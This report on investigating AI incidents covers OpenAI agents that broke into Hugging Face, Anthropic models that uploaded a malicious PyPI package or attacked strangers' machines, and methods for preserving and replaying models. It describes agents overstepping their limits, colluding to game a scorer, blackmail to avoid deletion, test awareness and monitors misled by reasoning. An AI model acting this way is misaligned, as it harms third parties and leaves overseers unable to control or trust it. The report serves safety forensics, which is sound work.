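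OpenAI says its agents reached the internet through flaws in package store software made by a third company, JFrog. According to Willison, JFrog released a version whose notes list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. The notes support OpenAI's claim that the software had serious flaws, but they don't establish which flaws the agents used.

Each party's records also contain information that the others lack. Hugging Face had to infer the attacker's aim from its actions, but the transcripts contain the agents' reasoning. They also distinguish hundreds of agents, which Hugging Face's summary refers to throughout as "the agent". A transcript may show an agent sending a command to Hugging Face, but Hugging Face's logs are better evidence of whether the command worked.

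Investigators can compare two sets of records by starting with details that appear in both, such as a credential or an account name. They then line up the times and list every event that appears in only one set. An action in Hugging Face's logs with no matching transcript could mean that a transcript is missing or false, or that somebody else was attacking at the same time. To test whether OpenAI's transcripts are complete, investigators could draw 100 random actions from the 17,600 and look for each in the transcripts. This test would not rely on the message board, so it could reveal agents that had never used it.

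The published reports differ on one point that is worth checking against logs. Wijk and colleagues write that on 10 July an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials and posted them to the board. OpenAI writes that on the same day an agent found 14 credentials, confirmed that the accounts had write access, and posted them. Perhaps only two of the 14 worked when the agent tested them, or perhaps the reports describe different agents. Hugging Face's login records could settle the question, because they should show which accounts the agents used and when.

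## Preserving the model and its environment

Even complete logs show only what an agent did on one occasion. To learn how likely it was to do the same thing again, or what would have stopped it, investigators have to rerun the model in conditions close to the original ones. They need the model state, meaning the exact weights, settings, instructions and surrounding software the model ran with. METR could not rerun the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

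### What makes up the model state

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds to text. Developers save copies of them, called checkpoints, during training. An agent's behaviour also depends on the environment the model runs in.

| Component | What to keep | What investigators lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The exact checkpoint, with a hash | Any way to rerun the model or examine its internal workings |
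| Instructions | The developer's standing instructions and the task, word for word | A way to test whether the wording encouraged the behaviour |
| Sampling settings | The randomness setting, the random seed and the limits on reasoning | A realistic estimate of how often the behaviour occurs |
| Tool software | The code that carries commands and outputs between the model and its tools | Knowledge of what the model could see and do |
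| Safety filters | Which filters were on, and their versions | A way to test whether a filter would have stopped the action |
| Context summaries | Every summary that replaced older text during the run | Knowledge of what the agent still had in front of it |
| Environment image | A copy of the container's files, programs and permissions | The routes that were open to the agent |
| Outside services | Recorded responses from websites and other systems, with dates | A way to give the agent the same responses again |

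A model's name is not enough to identify its weights. Anthropic's January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so testing the released version could produce different results. The second model that entered OpenAI's infrastructure on 19 July came from the same family as Astra, then the company's next planned model. But OpenAI says the two had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour.

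Instructions and tool software can matter as much as the weights. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and tool software from OpenAI's products instead of the generic instructions used for research models. An investigator who ran the original weights but different instructions could therefore mistake a common behaviour for a very rare one.

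The choice of task and the reasoning budget also affect the result of a replay. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board. Replays with randomly drawn tasks and a small reasoning budget would mostly miss the conditions that led to trouble.

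Context summaries are easy to overlook. An agent that runs for a day produces more text than the model can read at once, so software replaces the older text with a summary. In incident A, this happened twice during Claude Mythos 5's run of 1,881 actions. Anthropic found that the model's answers about whether it was affecting real systems changed abruptly at those points, especially after the second summary.

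The environment is harder to preserve than the weights because repairs destroy it. OpenAI wiped the compromised machines, began rebuilding the cluster, its database and its storage, and removed the package store from the agents' environment. These repairs were necessary, but investigators can now study the old set-up only from whatever copies staff made first. Nobody can keep the outside services as they were. JFrog has fixed flaws in its software and Hugging Face has rebuilt its servers, so the commands of 11 July would probably fail today, and if they did work, replaying them would be a second attack. Investigators need recorded or simulated responses in place of the live services.

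### Why the same prompt can give different output

At each step, a model computes a probability for every possible next token, and software picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks unlikely tokens. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most likely token, and at higher temperatures, a fixed random seed makes it repeat the same random picks.

Yet *CoRun* (2026), a paper on repeatable output, notes that the same prompt can produce different text even when users fix the sampling settings and the seed. This happens because computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer keeps only three significant figures, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101.

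Servers process many requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which a chip adds numbers. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one the model picks, and all the later text builds on that token. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, identified batch size as the main cause of such differences in September 2025, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). The type of chip and how engineers divide a model among chips can also change the result. In July, the number of requests reaching OpenAI's servers would have varied from moment to moment as tens of thousands of agents worked, so nobody is likely to reconstruct the original batches.

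Agents make the problem worse because their output affects what they read next. One changed token can produce a different command, which returns a different result, and the differences build up over a long run.

Engineers can remove the numerical variation, but doing so slows the model. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the basic calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, and got identical output in 1,000 runs of a small model, Qwen3-8B, with an overhead of about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a program for running models, cut the overhead to about 34%. The overhead for a single operation can be much larger. *CoRun* measured up to 36.2 times for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a model's work. On a shared server, other users' requests can slow down too. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed repeatable output slowed the whole batch by 56%.

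Newer methods try to avoid rewriting the calculations. *LLM-42* proposes generating text at normal speed, then checking it and redoing any part that does not match, so the extra computation goes mainly to requests that need it. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the batch size and layout fixed and uses ordinary software, though this wastes computing power when few requests are running. *Vosti* (2026) proves mathematically, in advance, that a system will give repeatable output if certain assumptions hold.

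If the original run used a repeatable mode, investigators can rerun the model on the same inputs, and it should write exactly the text in the transcript. Any difference would suggest that somebody had altered the text or supplied the wrong model. The repeatable mode must be in use before an incident occurs, and its overhead may be justified for a dangerous test. The check would not expose the falsified tool calls of July, because the false outputs were among the model's inputs.

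Most experiments do not need identical output. Investigators can feed the recorded text back into the model and let it continue from there many times. This method, called resampling, benefits from randomness because it estimates how often the model takes each course of action.

### How many replays are enough

A set of replays can miss rare behaviour by luck, just as a sample of messages can miss a small gap in the records. If an action has probability *p* in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is:

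1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If an action has a 0.1% chance of occurring in each run, the chance that it occurs at least once in 1,000 replays is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. Reaching 95% takes about 3,000 replays. The table compares these figures with the expected number of cases among 30,000 agents. The 30,000 is illustrative, because OpenAI has disclosed only that it launched tens of thousands.

| Chance per run | Replays for a 95% chance of seeing it | Expected cases among 30,000 agents |
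|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 3,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 30 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 3 |

A careful reconstruction can miss a behaviour that would almost certainly appear in the original test. If about 30 of the 30,000 agents in that test would take an action, an investigator who runs 100 replays has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. The same problem affects tests of a fix. If a developer changes the model and sees no bad cases in 1,000 replays, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean about 90 cases in another test of 30,000 agents.

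Observing an action is also easier than measuring how often it occurs. If it occurs in three of 3,000 replays, the estimated rate is 0.1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.3%.

Replaying 3,000 runs like Anthropic's in full, at 10 to 34 hours each, would take between 30,000 and 102,000 hours of running time, though many could run at once. Investigators can save time by restarting the model shortly before the action they are studying. However, Anthropic acknowledges that the model may then misbehave partly because the earlier text already contains misbehaviour.

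The formula also assumes that agents do not influence one another, which was untrue in July. Starting a message board may have been rare, but Wijk and colleagues found that, of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part. Suppose that one agent in 10,000 would start a board unprompted. Among 30,000 agents, there is a 95% chance that at least one does so, and the rest can then find the board. Among 100 agents, the chance is 1%. A small replay would therefore nearly always look safe, and so would a large one that isolated the agents from one another.

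Because many agents started from the same model state, the incident itself effectively replayed some behaviours. Agents had set up another message board about five hours before the main one, and the founder of the main board did not know about it. On 9 July two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. These repetitions show that the behaviour was not a fluke, but they can't be used to estimate how often it occurs, because an agent that found an existing board had no reason to start its own.

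### The model OpenAI locked away

OpenAI restricted its internal research model in stages. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work using that family of models, and the company had locked down the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and of others derived from it. On 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint from the family, which had seen little use. OpenAI moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

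On 28 July, a day before METR's work began, OpenAI announced that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI said that its own researchers, like METR, could not use the model.

OpenAI had good security reasons for this. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without safeguards, and nobody could take the copy back. The model had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, so a thief would gain a capable hacking tool. Every person with access and every extra copy gives a thief another opportunity. Using the model is also risky, because an agent with working tools might attack something again. OpenAI also had reason to distrust its own systems, since on 19 July agents had obtained tokens for the service that stored some of the company's secrets.

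The case for access is that testing any other model could not have answered the same questions. OpenAI had trained the research model, which ran nearly all the agents in the attack, to be persistent and to work with other agents, the two traits an investigator would most want to test. GPT-5.6 Sol was a poor substitute. With the research model, METR could have deleted other agents' messages from a transcript and seen whether the agent still joined the attack. It could also have told the agent that its task might be impossible and checked whether the agent stopped. Anthropic could still run the internal research model from its incident C, and by doing so it learned that the model's decision to stop had probably been lucky.

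In the first days, security should have come first, because OpenAI did not yet know every route its agents had used. The argument for a total ban was weaker by the time METR's last visit ended on 16 August, more than three weeks after the lockdown. Encrypting a model does not destroy it, and OpenAI already has conditions for bringing restricted models back into use, including limits on network access, monitoring and review. OpenAI could have met both needs with supervised queries on isolated hardware:

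1. OpenAI's staff decrypt one copy of the weights on machines with no connection to any network. Two people must approve each session.
2. The investigators choose the transcripts, the edits and the number of repetitions. Staff load them and run the model while the investigators watch.
3. The model gets no working tools. Software returns recorded or simulated outputs, so any command it writes remains text.
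4. The machine logs every input and output. Staff check the results for working attack methods before anything leaves the room, but the investigators can read all of them on site.
5. Staff wipe the machine at the end and leave the encrypted master copy untouched.

Investigators would also need proof that they were querying the right model. If somebody hashed the model at the time of the incident, a matching hash is the best evidence. Otherwise, investigators can feed recorded transcripts into the model and measure the probability it assigns to each token the agent wrote. The original model should usually assign those tokens higher probabilities than a substitute would, although a closely related checkpoint might be hard to distinguish from the original.

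A model may behave differently in such sessions if it recognises that the outputs are simulated, and three people could not run thousands of long replays in a few days. The sessions would also need isolated machines powerful enough to run a model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, at a time when OpenAI's engineers were busy with repairs. But even a few hundred short continuations could have tested whether common behaviours, such as joining the attack, depended on messages from other agents.

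### A minimum preservation package

Developers do not need to keep everything forever. For any test that gives a model hacking tasks or runs it with safety filters off, they should keep enough to restart it:

- The exact checkpoint and, if they exist, the ones saved just before and after it, all encrypted and hashed.
- The instructions, task, sampling settings, filter settings and context summaries for every run.
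- The tool software, the environment image and the version of the software that ran the model.
- Recorded responses from outside services, with the time of each.
- A list of where every copy is and who can decrypt it. OpenAI's late discovery of another checkpoint shows why this is needed.
- A record of a successful restart, made while the original engineers and hardware are still available.

A reasonable period is 12 months after every such test, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. Anthropic discovered its January incident in August, about seven months later, so under a six-month rule it could have deleted the evidence before anyone knew it mattered. Once somebody identifies an incident, the developer should keep the package for at least three years or until a year after the last investigation ends, whichever is later. These periods are a judgement, and experience may show they are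 too short.

Storing model weights is cheap. Suppose a model has two trillion weights of two bytes each, and storage costs $25 per terabyte a month. One checkpoint takes up 4 terabytes and costs $1,200 a year to store. A hundred checkpoints would cost $120,000 a year, less than a third of the value of the model use METR needed over six days. Keeping hardware and software that can still run an old model is likely to cost more than storing it.

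Privacy is a harder problem, because a faithful copy of the environment includes whatever the agent stole. A copy from July could contain Hugging Face's credentials and rows from private datasets. In Anthropic's incident B, the model downloaded user data in bulk. Developers should tell the victims what they are keeping, make sure stolen credentials no longer work, and encrypt personal data under a separate key. For experiments, they can replace the data with invented values of the same length and format and record each replacement.

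Longer retention also gives thieves more time to steal the model, so the master copy should stay offline. The developer could split the decryption key with an outside body so that neither can open the file alone. This would prevent secret use of the model, but only a binding promise or a legal duty to keep the file would address the risk that the developer deletes it.

Anthropic has made part of such a promise. In November 2025 it committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. That should cover Claude Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7, but it is less clear whether it covers the early version of Opus 4.6 from the January incident. The commitment also does not give outsiders a right to query the models. OpenAI says it has quarantined and restricted its research model, which guards the weights but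 does not commit the company to keeping them.

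## Working out why a model acted as it did

Investigators can use a preserved model to count how often it repeats an action, but they still have to explain the action. In July, Anthropic said its models had believed their real targets were simulated. It based this explanation on the models' chains of thought, in which they regularly called the internet a simulation. Anthropic withdrew the explanation in September, after it had edited the evidence in the transcripts, rerun the models, and concluded that their reasoning was biased towards calling the internet simulated.

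The right remedy depends on the explanation. If a model attacks a real company only because it cannot tell that the company is real, clearer labels would stop it. If the model would have attacked the company anyway, the developer has to change the model or restrict what it can do.

### Four explanations for the same action

At least four explanations could fit Claude Mythos 5's decision to upload a malicious package to PyPI:

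- **Inability:** the model could not tell a real network from a simulated one, or had no working way to stop.
- **Honest mistake:** it could tell them apart and weighed the evidence fairly, but the evidence misled it.
- **Biased reasoning:** the evidence pointed to a real network, and the model kept explaining it away in favour of a conclusion that let it finish its task.
- **Knowing disregard:** it recognised that it was going beyond its limits and carried on.

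The action looks the same in every case, so investigators need evidence of what would have changed it.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model misreads the evidence even when shown it separately, or tries to stop and fails | It reads the evidence correctly when asked separately, or ignores a working way to stop |
| Honest mistake | Its behaviour changes when the evidence becomes clearer | Its doubts grow but its behaviour stays the same |
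| Biased reasoning | It reads the same evidence differently once it has committed to a plan | It applies the same standard to evidence for and against its plan |
| Knowing disregard | It states the limit and then crosses it | It stops when it learns of the limit |

A single run can need more than one explanation. In Anthropic's incident D, the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abort the task, but a misconfiguration blocked the command, and it tried seven more times later in the run. The blocked command explains why the run continued, but not why the model then broke into a stranger's machine, which it could have left alone. The model did not question whether it had permission in any of its reasoning passages, and it raised the possibility that the machine belonged to somebody unrelated to the exercise in only 1% of them.

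*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, uses a simpler division. It calls a bad action misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent, and a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it. Biased reasoning is hard to classify this way, because a model that has argued itself out of a correct conclusion does not fully know that it is doing harm, but is partly responsible for not knowing. Courts face a similar difficulty with people who carry contraband across a border and deliberately avoid finding out what it is.

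### What "motive" can mean for a model

Investigators can say that a model "believed" or "wanted" something without assuming that it has experiences. The Alignment Forum post defines a motivation as a simple factor that helps to explain a model's behaviour across a variety of contexts. Under this definition, a claim about motive is a prediction that investigators can test by changing the factor.

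In one example from the post, researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to make a small change to a code library, but many existing errors blocked the change. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the block, which its instructions did not allow, instead of fixing the errors. Its reasoning often included remarks that fixing them would be a lot of work. The model took the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors, as would be expected if it was avoiding work. When asked about the situation in the third person, it never advised leaving the errors alone, though an honest misunderstanding of the instructions should sometimes have led it to do so.

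The researchers then tested whether the model would hide what it had done. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, and it did not choose the narrower review more often after cheating. They concluded that the model's choices showed a real pattern of laziness, but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment.

This approach works less well if a model has no consistent motives. The post notes that a model may represent different things at different points in a text, or that one part of the network may drive an action while another represents disapproval of it. The question "did it know?" would then have no single answer. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. An investigator can avoid part of this dispute by reporting which evidence changed which behaviour, and how often.

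### Four methods and their limits

Anthropic mainly read the models' actions and chains of thought. Reading them is the best way to discover an explanation nobody had thought of, but chains of thought do not include everything that affects a model's actions, and the reasons they do include may be excuses.

Staff also asked the model follow-up questions by cutting a transcript off at a chosen point, inserting a question from a human and sampling the model's reply many times. The replies depended on the wording. A general question such as "What's going on?" often drew a different answer from a direct question about whether the model was on the real internet. Each reply is also new text written in response to the question, so it may not describe what influenced the original action.

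Interpretability tools examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Anthropic used one tool that turns activations into a paragraph of explanation and another that scores how closely the activations resemble those that usually come before a given word. The first tool's explanations can contain invented details, and the second gives scores only for single words. Anthropic gives more weight to a result when both tools agree.

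Resampling from edited transcripts comes closest to an ordinary experiment. Staff add or remove a clue and measure how often the model still takes the action. Another model simulates the outputs of outside systems, and a model grader classifies what happened. The simulated outputs may be unconvincing, and any edit can have side effects. In incident C, the internal research model stopped its attack in 5.5% of replays, but in 14% when staff inserted a neutral sentence at the start of its reasoning. Investigators should therefore compare each meaningful edit with a neutral one. Otherwise, they may attribute an effect to a clue's content when any inserted text would have had the same effect.

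Anthropic says it trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This is a weak reason, since both methods rely on the model's own account, which misled Anthropic in July. Resampling deserves more weight in judging whether a stated belief caused an action, because it shows whether the action changes when the belief does.

### The experiments on Mythos 5

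Mythos 5 had strong evidence that it was on the real internet. At action 81 of its run, it wrote that PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action, it wrote that uploading its package to the real PyPI would not be acceptable, but then that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

To test whether the model could recognise such evidence, Anthropic showed each tool output from the incident to a separate copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. These copies judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly labelled new evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1%. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed whether the other 27% was real. Three cases are 1% of roughly 300, so the comparison seems to cover only part of the run's 1,881 actions.

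The result is good evidence against inability, because separate copies of the same model usually read the output correctly. It is weaker evidence of bias. The copies were asked directly whether the output was real, which nobody had asked the original model. The original model's instructions also said it had no internet access, which gave it a reason for doubt that the copies lacked. A fair-minded reader who had been told this would expect a good simulation to produce realistic outputs.

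But an initial belief can justify ignoring only so much evidence. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that its surroundings are simulated, which is odds of 99 to 1. Suppose also that each realistic output is twice as likely to come from the real internet as from a simulation. Each output then halves the odds:

odds of a simulation after *n* outputs = 99 ÷ 2^*n*

After seven outputs, the odds of a simulation are 99 to 128, so the model should think it slightly more likely that it is on the real internet. This calculation assumes that each output is independent evidence. If the simulation could be a perfect copy of the internet, more realistic outputs would be little evidence either way, and the model would have to test its surroundings some other way. Mythos 5 never did so systematically after it reached the internet.

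The model also became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model about this. Shortly after the model committed to uploading the package, around action 70, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package around action 1,400. An honest mistake does not easily explain this decline, because evidence that the internet was real had been accumulating throughout.

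Two smaller experiments suggest that the answers depended on more than the evidence. The model acknowledged possible harm at similar rates just after a dangerous action (13% of answers) and after other actions (17%). When the question described the answer as a private note that operators would not read, the rate rose from 13% to 27%. Anthropic suggests that the model suppresses its concerns when it writes to people. The promise of privacy may instead have hinted that a different answer was wanted.

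#### More doubt, the same behaviour

The most informative experiment began at action 67, just before the model committed to the upload. Anthropic edited the preceding output to include signs of a real system, such as genuine-looking certificate details, and let the model continue for five turns. The share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took harmful actions outside its sandbox stayed near 45%.

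If Anthropic measured both figures on the same runs, many of the runs must have combined doubt with harmful action. Only 12% of runs did not mention that the target might be real, so even if all of those were harmful, at least another 33% of runs were too:

45% − (100% − 88%) = 33%

In at least a third of the edited runs, then, the model would have acknowledged that the target might be real and gone ahead anyway. The unedited runs do not support the same conclusion, because the 11% in which the model expressed doubt and the 45% in which it acted might have no runs in common.

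The experiment undermines Anthropic's July explanation. If a belief that the internet was simulated had mainly driven the attack, weakening that belief would have lowered the attack rate, but the rate did not change. The experiment does not show that the model knew the truth during the original run. "Might be real" can mean anything from a faint doubt to near certainty. In one exchange, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered it to 1 or 2% at most when the questioner asked why it was proceeding. In all cases where the model admitted some possibility of harm and staff asked why it was continuing, it retreated to complete certainty 56% of the time and stopped or narrowed its actions 7% of the time.

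When Anthropic added a line to the output stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica, the model no longer uploaded the package by its original route in any run, although it looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of them. This counts against the strongest form of knowing disregard, in which the model would attack a target it had been plainly told was real. The result is only partly reassuring, because looking for a simulated target is harmless if the model can recognise one, but Mythos 5 had already mistaken the real PyPI for a simulation.

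The position of a warning also mattered. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% when three of its own turns came between the reminder and the action. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The line about the live host also appeared in the most recent output, so its effect might have faded in the same way over a run of 1,881 actions.

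The interpretability results add little, and Anthropic considers them inconclusive by themselves. While the model was calling its environment simulated, the tool that writes explanations found signs that the environment was real at 44 of 234 actions (19%). The tool also repeatedly described the model as rationalising in 103 of 2,430 follow-up answers (4%) claiming that no harm was possible. Those answers contained arguments for continuing, so the tool may just have been describing the text.

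Together, the experiments best fit biased reasoning along with what Anthropic calls recklessness, meaning that the model kept going unless it was certain the harm would be real. They do not establish whether it ever knowingly lied about its conclusions.

### The same tests on other models

The other incidents produced different patterns, which is a reason not to give all four the same explanation. The table shows how often the models continued when Anthropic changed the evidence.

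| Model | Change to the transcript | Continued before the change | Continued after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the network was real | About 45% | About 45% |
| Internal research model | A fictitious company in place of the real one | 94.5% | 100% |
| Internal research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | 94.5% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | A registration record showing an established business | 69% | 67% |
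| Opus 4.7 | A banner saying that access was not permitted | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A firm note from the operator forbidding access | 69% | 0% |

When asked, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in 89% of answers that its target was real, but in 75% it also said that it had permission. It often guessed that the company had an arrangement with the organisers, because the site was reachable from the exercise and shared the fictional target's name. This explains why signs that access was forbidden made a difference but more proof that the company was real did not. Most of the remaining 23% only read pages or data.

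Opus 4.7's behaviour therefore comes closest to an honest, though careless, mistake. The question of permission came up in its reasoning in only 1.5% of replays. When staff asked who had authorised the attack, it answered every time that nobody had. Those answers are weaker evidence than the table, because a pointed question may lead a model to give the answer the questioner seems to expect.

The internal research model tried harder to find out where it was. After its target machine shut down, it spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real, then wrongly decided that it was inside a sealed replica. Separate copies of the model judged that 66% of the evidence from these tests came from real systems, compared with 31% in the original reasoning. The model reached the same conclusion in 75% of replays. Unlike Mythos 5, it at least partly admitted its bias whenever staff asked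 about it.

The model also lacked a good way to stop. Anthropic changed the model's instructions to offer a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty. In replays starting when the model found that its target had shut down, it used the command every time within four turns. In replays starting later, when it was deliberating about whether the internet was real, it used it only 40% of the time within ten turns. The lack of such a command contributed to the incident, and offering one would have worked best early on.

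The model's eventual decision to stop is hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't know whether the model's decisions about stopping were independent of each other or closely linked. The model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, but it might have had many opportunities to stop. If each set of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have had about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions and a 95% chance within 530. If its decisions were closely linked, a model that failed to stop once might have gone on indefinitely.

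Anthropic also put other models at the same decision points. On the turn after action 67, Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of replays, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 held back in all of them, so the situation alone did not force the upload. But at the point where the internal research model began attacking neighbouring machines, Opus 5 almost never held back, much like the original model. Comparing models at only one decision point could therefore make Opus 5 look much safer than the original model or no safer.

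### Why OpenAI's agents joined the attack

OpenAI's agents did not claim that Hugging Face was simulated. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The investigators found no agent that had decided the attack was an intended part of the test, although they searched only 10 to 30 transcripts. The evidence suggests that the agents knew the attack was out of scope and carried it out anyway.

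The agents' reasons for joining are less clear. Wijk and colleagues write that agents thought the message board's research into cheating would be broadly useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. But in their analysis of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour, self-interest was a more common motive than helping. The AI analyst, which could assign several motives to each agent, found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 were looking for solutions or other agents' records, 25 joined partly because of another agent's assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help peers or the group. When the analyst chose a single main motive for each agent, about 60% wanted to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% wanted solutions or records.

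These categories overlap because a way to fool the scorer would have helped every agent on the board. The investigators also did not have time to check the tags in detail. Still, the figures do not support the claim that most agents joined mainly to help the group.

The best evidence of helpfulness comes from other projects, where agents took risks that could benefit only others. Some volunteered for experiments that might crash their own runs, and one left behind a script that would report on the scorer, justifying this as altruistic. But many volunteers believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose. Before agreeing, one wrote that its utility was "maybe already near zero". The agent that had first proposed the reporting scripts deleted its own shortly before submitting, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

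Investigators could distinguish these motives by replaying the point where the agent volunteered, changing only one thing so that it still had a good chance of passing its own task. If it volunteered as often as before, a tendency to help would be the better explanation. METR could not run this test on the main model because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

Some agents gave their reasons for overriding a limit they had recognised. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The few agents that considered alerting a human thought it was not their job or saw no easy way to do it, and none looked for one. Some took their concerns to the message board instead, treating other agents as the authority.

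The agents also mistakenly believed that the scorer would check their transcripts. They had already worked out how to generate the answers to their tasks and could have passed by submitting them. They knew the attack was out of scope, but their false belief made it seem useful. An investigator needs to report both facts, because the mistake alone would make the agents look confused, and their disregard for the scope alone would not explain why they saw a use for the attack.

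### The case for model forensics

The Alignment Forum post uses the term "model forensics" for investigating why a model took a worrying action. It proposes a neutral inquiry that can either clear a model of intentional harm or build a convincing case against it. According to the post, the model's motive affects what protection the developer needs. If a model deleted monitoring code because it was trying to make a program faster, a filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them might be enough. A model that was deliberately escaping oversight would look for a way round the filter, so the developer would need stronger and more expensive protection.

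The post describes ten cases in which worrying behaviour turned out to have a more innocent explanation. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 seemed deceptive when it made up search results after testers had inserted defamatory claims about Anthropic. Investigators found that the model had taken the claims for an attempt to manipulate it and was ignoring them, as it had been trained to do. In another, researchers studied Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailing people who planned to delete it. Removing one instruction to consider what its situation meant for its goals cut the blackmail rate from 86% to 18%.

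These cases show that an alarming action doesn't prove a bad motive. They don't show how often the innocent explanation is right, because they were chosen to make that point. "Innocent" also has a broad meaning here. In one of the ten cases, Claude Mythos Preview took overly aggressive actions because its drive to finish a task outweighed the risks. Anthropic's September assessment describes reckless behaviour by the same model as an earlier, milder form of the misalignment behind its incidents. Calling such a case innocent may mean only that the model was not plotting against anyone.

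Investigators also find it difficult to stay neutral. According to the post, a particularly important use of forensics is gathering evidence against models that really are misaligned, to justify an expensive response. A developer, by contrast, has an interest in showing that its model only made a mistake. Both sides can limit the influence of these interests by writing down what each explanation predicts before they run an experiment, and by publishing the tests that failed. A failed test does not prove that a model is innocent, because the test may have been badly designed.

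Some critics doubt that any finding would persuade a company to withdraw a profitable model. According to the post, though, companies have many options short of withdrawal, such as closer monitoring or more staff and computing power for safety. This is reasonable, but it makes precise findings more important. To choose among these options, a company needs to know how the model behaves when it is uncertain about harm, and it can't learn that from a verdict of "misaligned" or "mistaken".

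### Replays that look like tests, and graders that believe excuses

A replayed model may notice that it is in a test, which is a serious problem when investigators want to know whether it thought its surroundings were real. Anthropic built simulated hacking exercises that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had treated something as fake. Mythos 5 usually called the whole environment simulated, but in 24% of its harmful runs it accepted that the infrastructure was real and decided that the people were bots or actors. It was right about the people, so the rates cannot be used to estimate how often the models would do the same on the real internet.

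Noticing a test could raise or lower a model's measured rate of bad actions, so investigators cannot assume that it makes the model behave better. The Alignment Forum post cites work by Lindner and colleagues in which Google's Gemini models sometimes recognised that a setting was testing for a bad action and took the action on purpose.

Restarting from a real transcript reduces this problem, because the earlier outputs came from real systems and only the continuation is simulated. To check the simulated part, investigators could mix its outputs with genuine ones, show them unlabeled to a fresh copy of the model and ask which are real. If the copy can easily tell them apart, the replayed model probably could too.

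The graders are a separate source of error, and Anthropic could not check all their classifications by hand. It has the most confidence in comparisons between conditions, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient should affect both sides equally. The rate a grader reports is:

reported rate = true rate × share of harmful runs caught + (1 − true rate) × share of harmless runs wrongly flagged

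Suppose that 45% of runs are harmful with or without an added clue, and that the grader catches 80% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. It therefore flags about 39% of runs in both conditions. This understates the harmful rate, but the investigator still correctly concludes that the clue made no difference.

Now suppose the clue leads the model to write longer justifications, and these cause the grader to miss more cases, so that it catches only 60%. The reported rate falls to about 30%, even though the model's behavior has not improved. The same kind of error could hide a real increase by making the rate look flat.

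Anthropic found that Mythos 5's reasoning had skewed the results of one of its monitoring systems, which uses a model to judge transcripts. The system flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because the reasoning led the system to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the commands and outputs, the system flagged about 50%. Investigators who want to count harmful actions should therefore hide the chain of thought from the grader and use a separate grader to classify the reasoning.

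Investigators still need the chain of thought. The Alignment Forum post argues that even a tool that could correctly answer any yes-or-no question about a model would not be enough, because investigators would still have to think of the right questions. Anthropic probably would not have tested whether its internal research model thought it was inside a sealed replica of the internet if the model had not written that down. If future models reason in a form that people cannot read, investigators could still rerun them but would know much less about what to change.

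## Tracing causes in training, infrastructure and management

An agent's reasoning explains only part of an incident. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about a scorer, but people had given them impossible tasks, trained them to persist, connected them to a shared package store and let testing continue after an alert. An investigator has to work out which of these conditions contributed to the attack.

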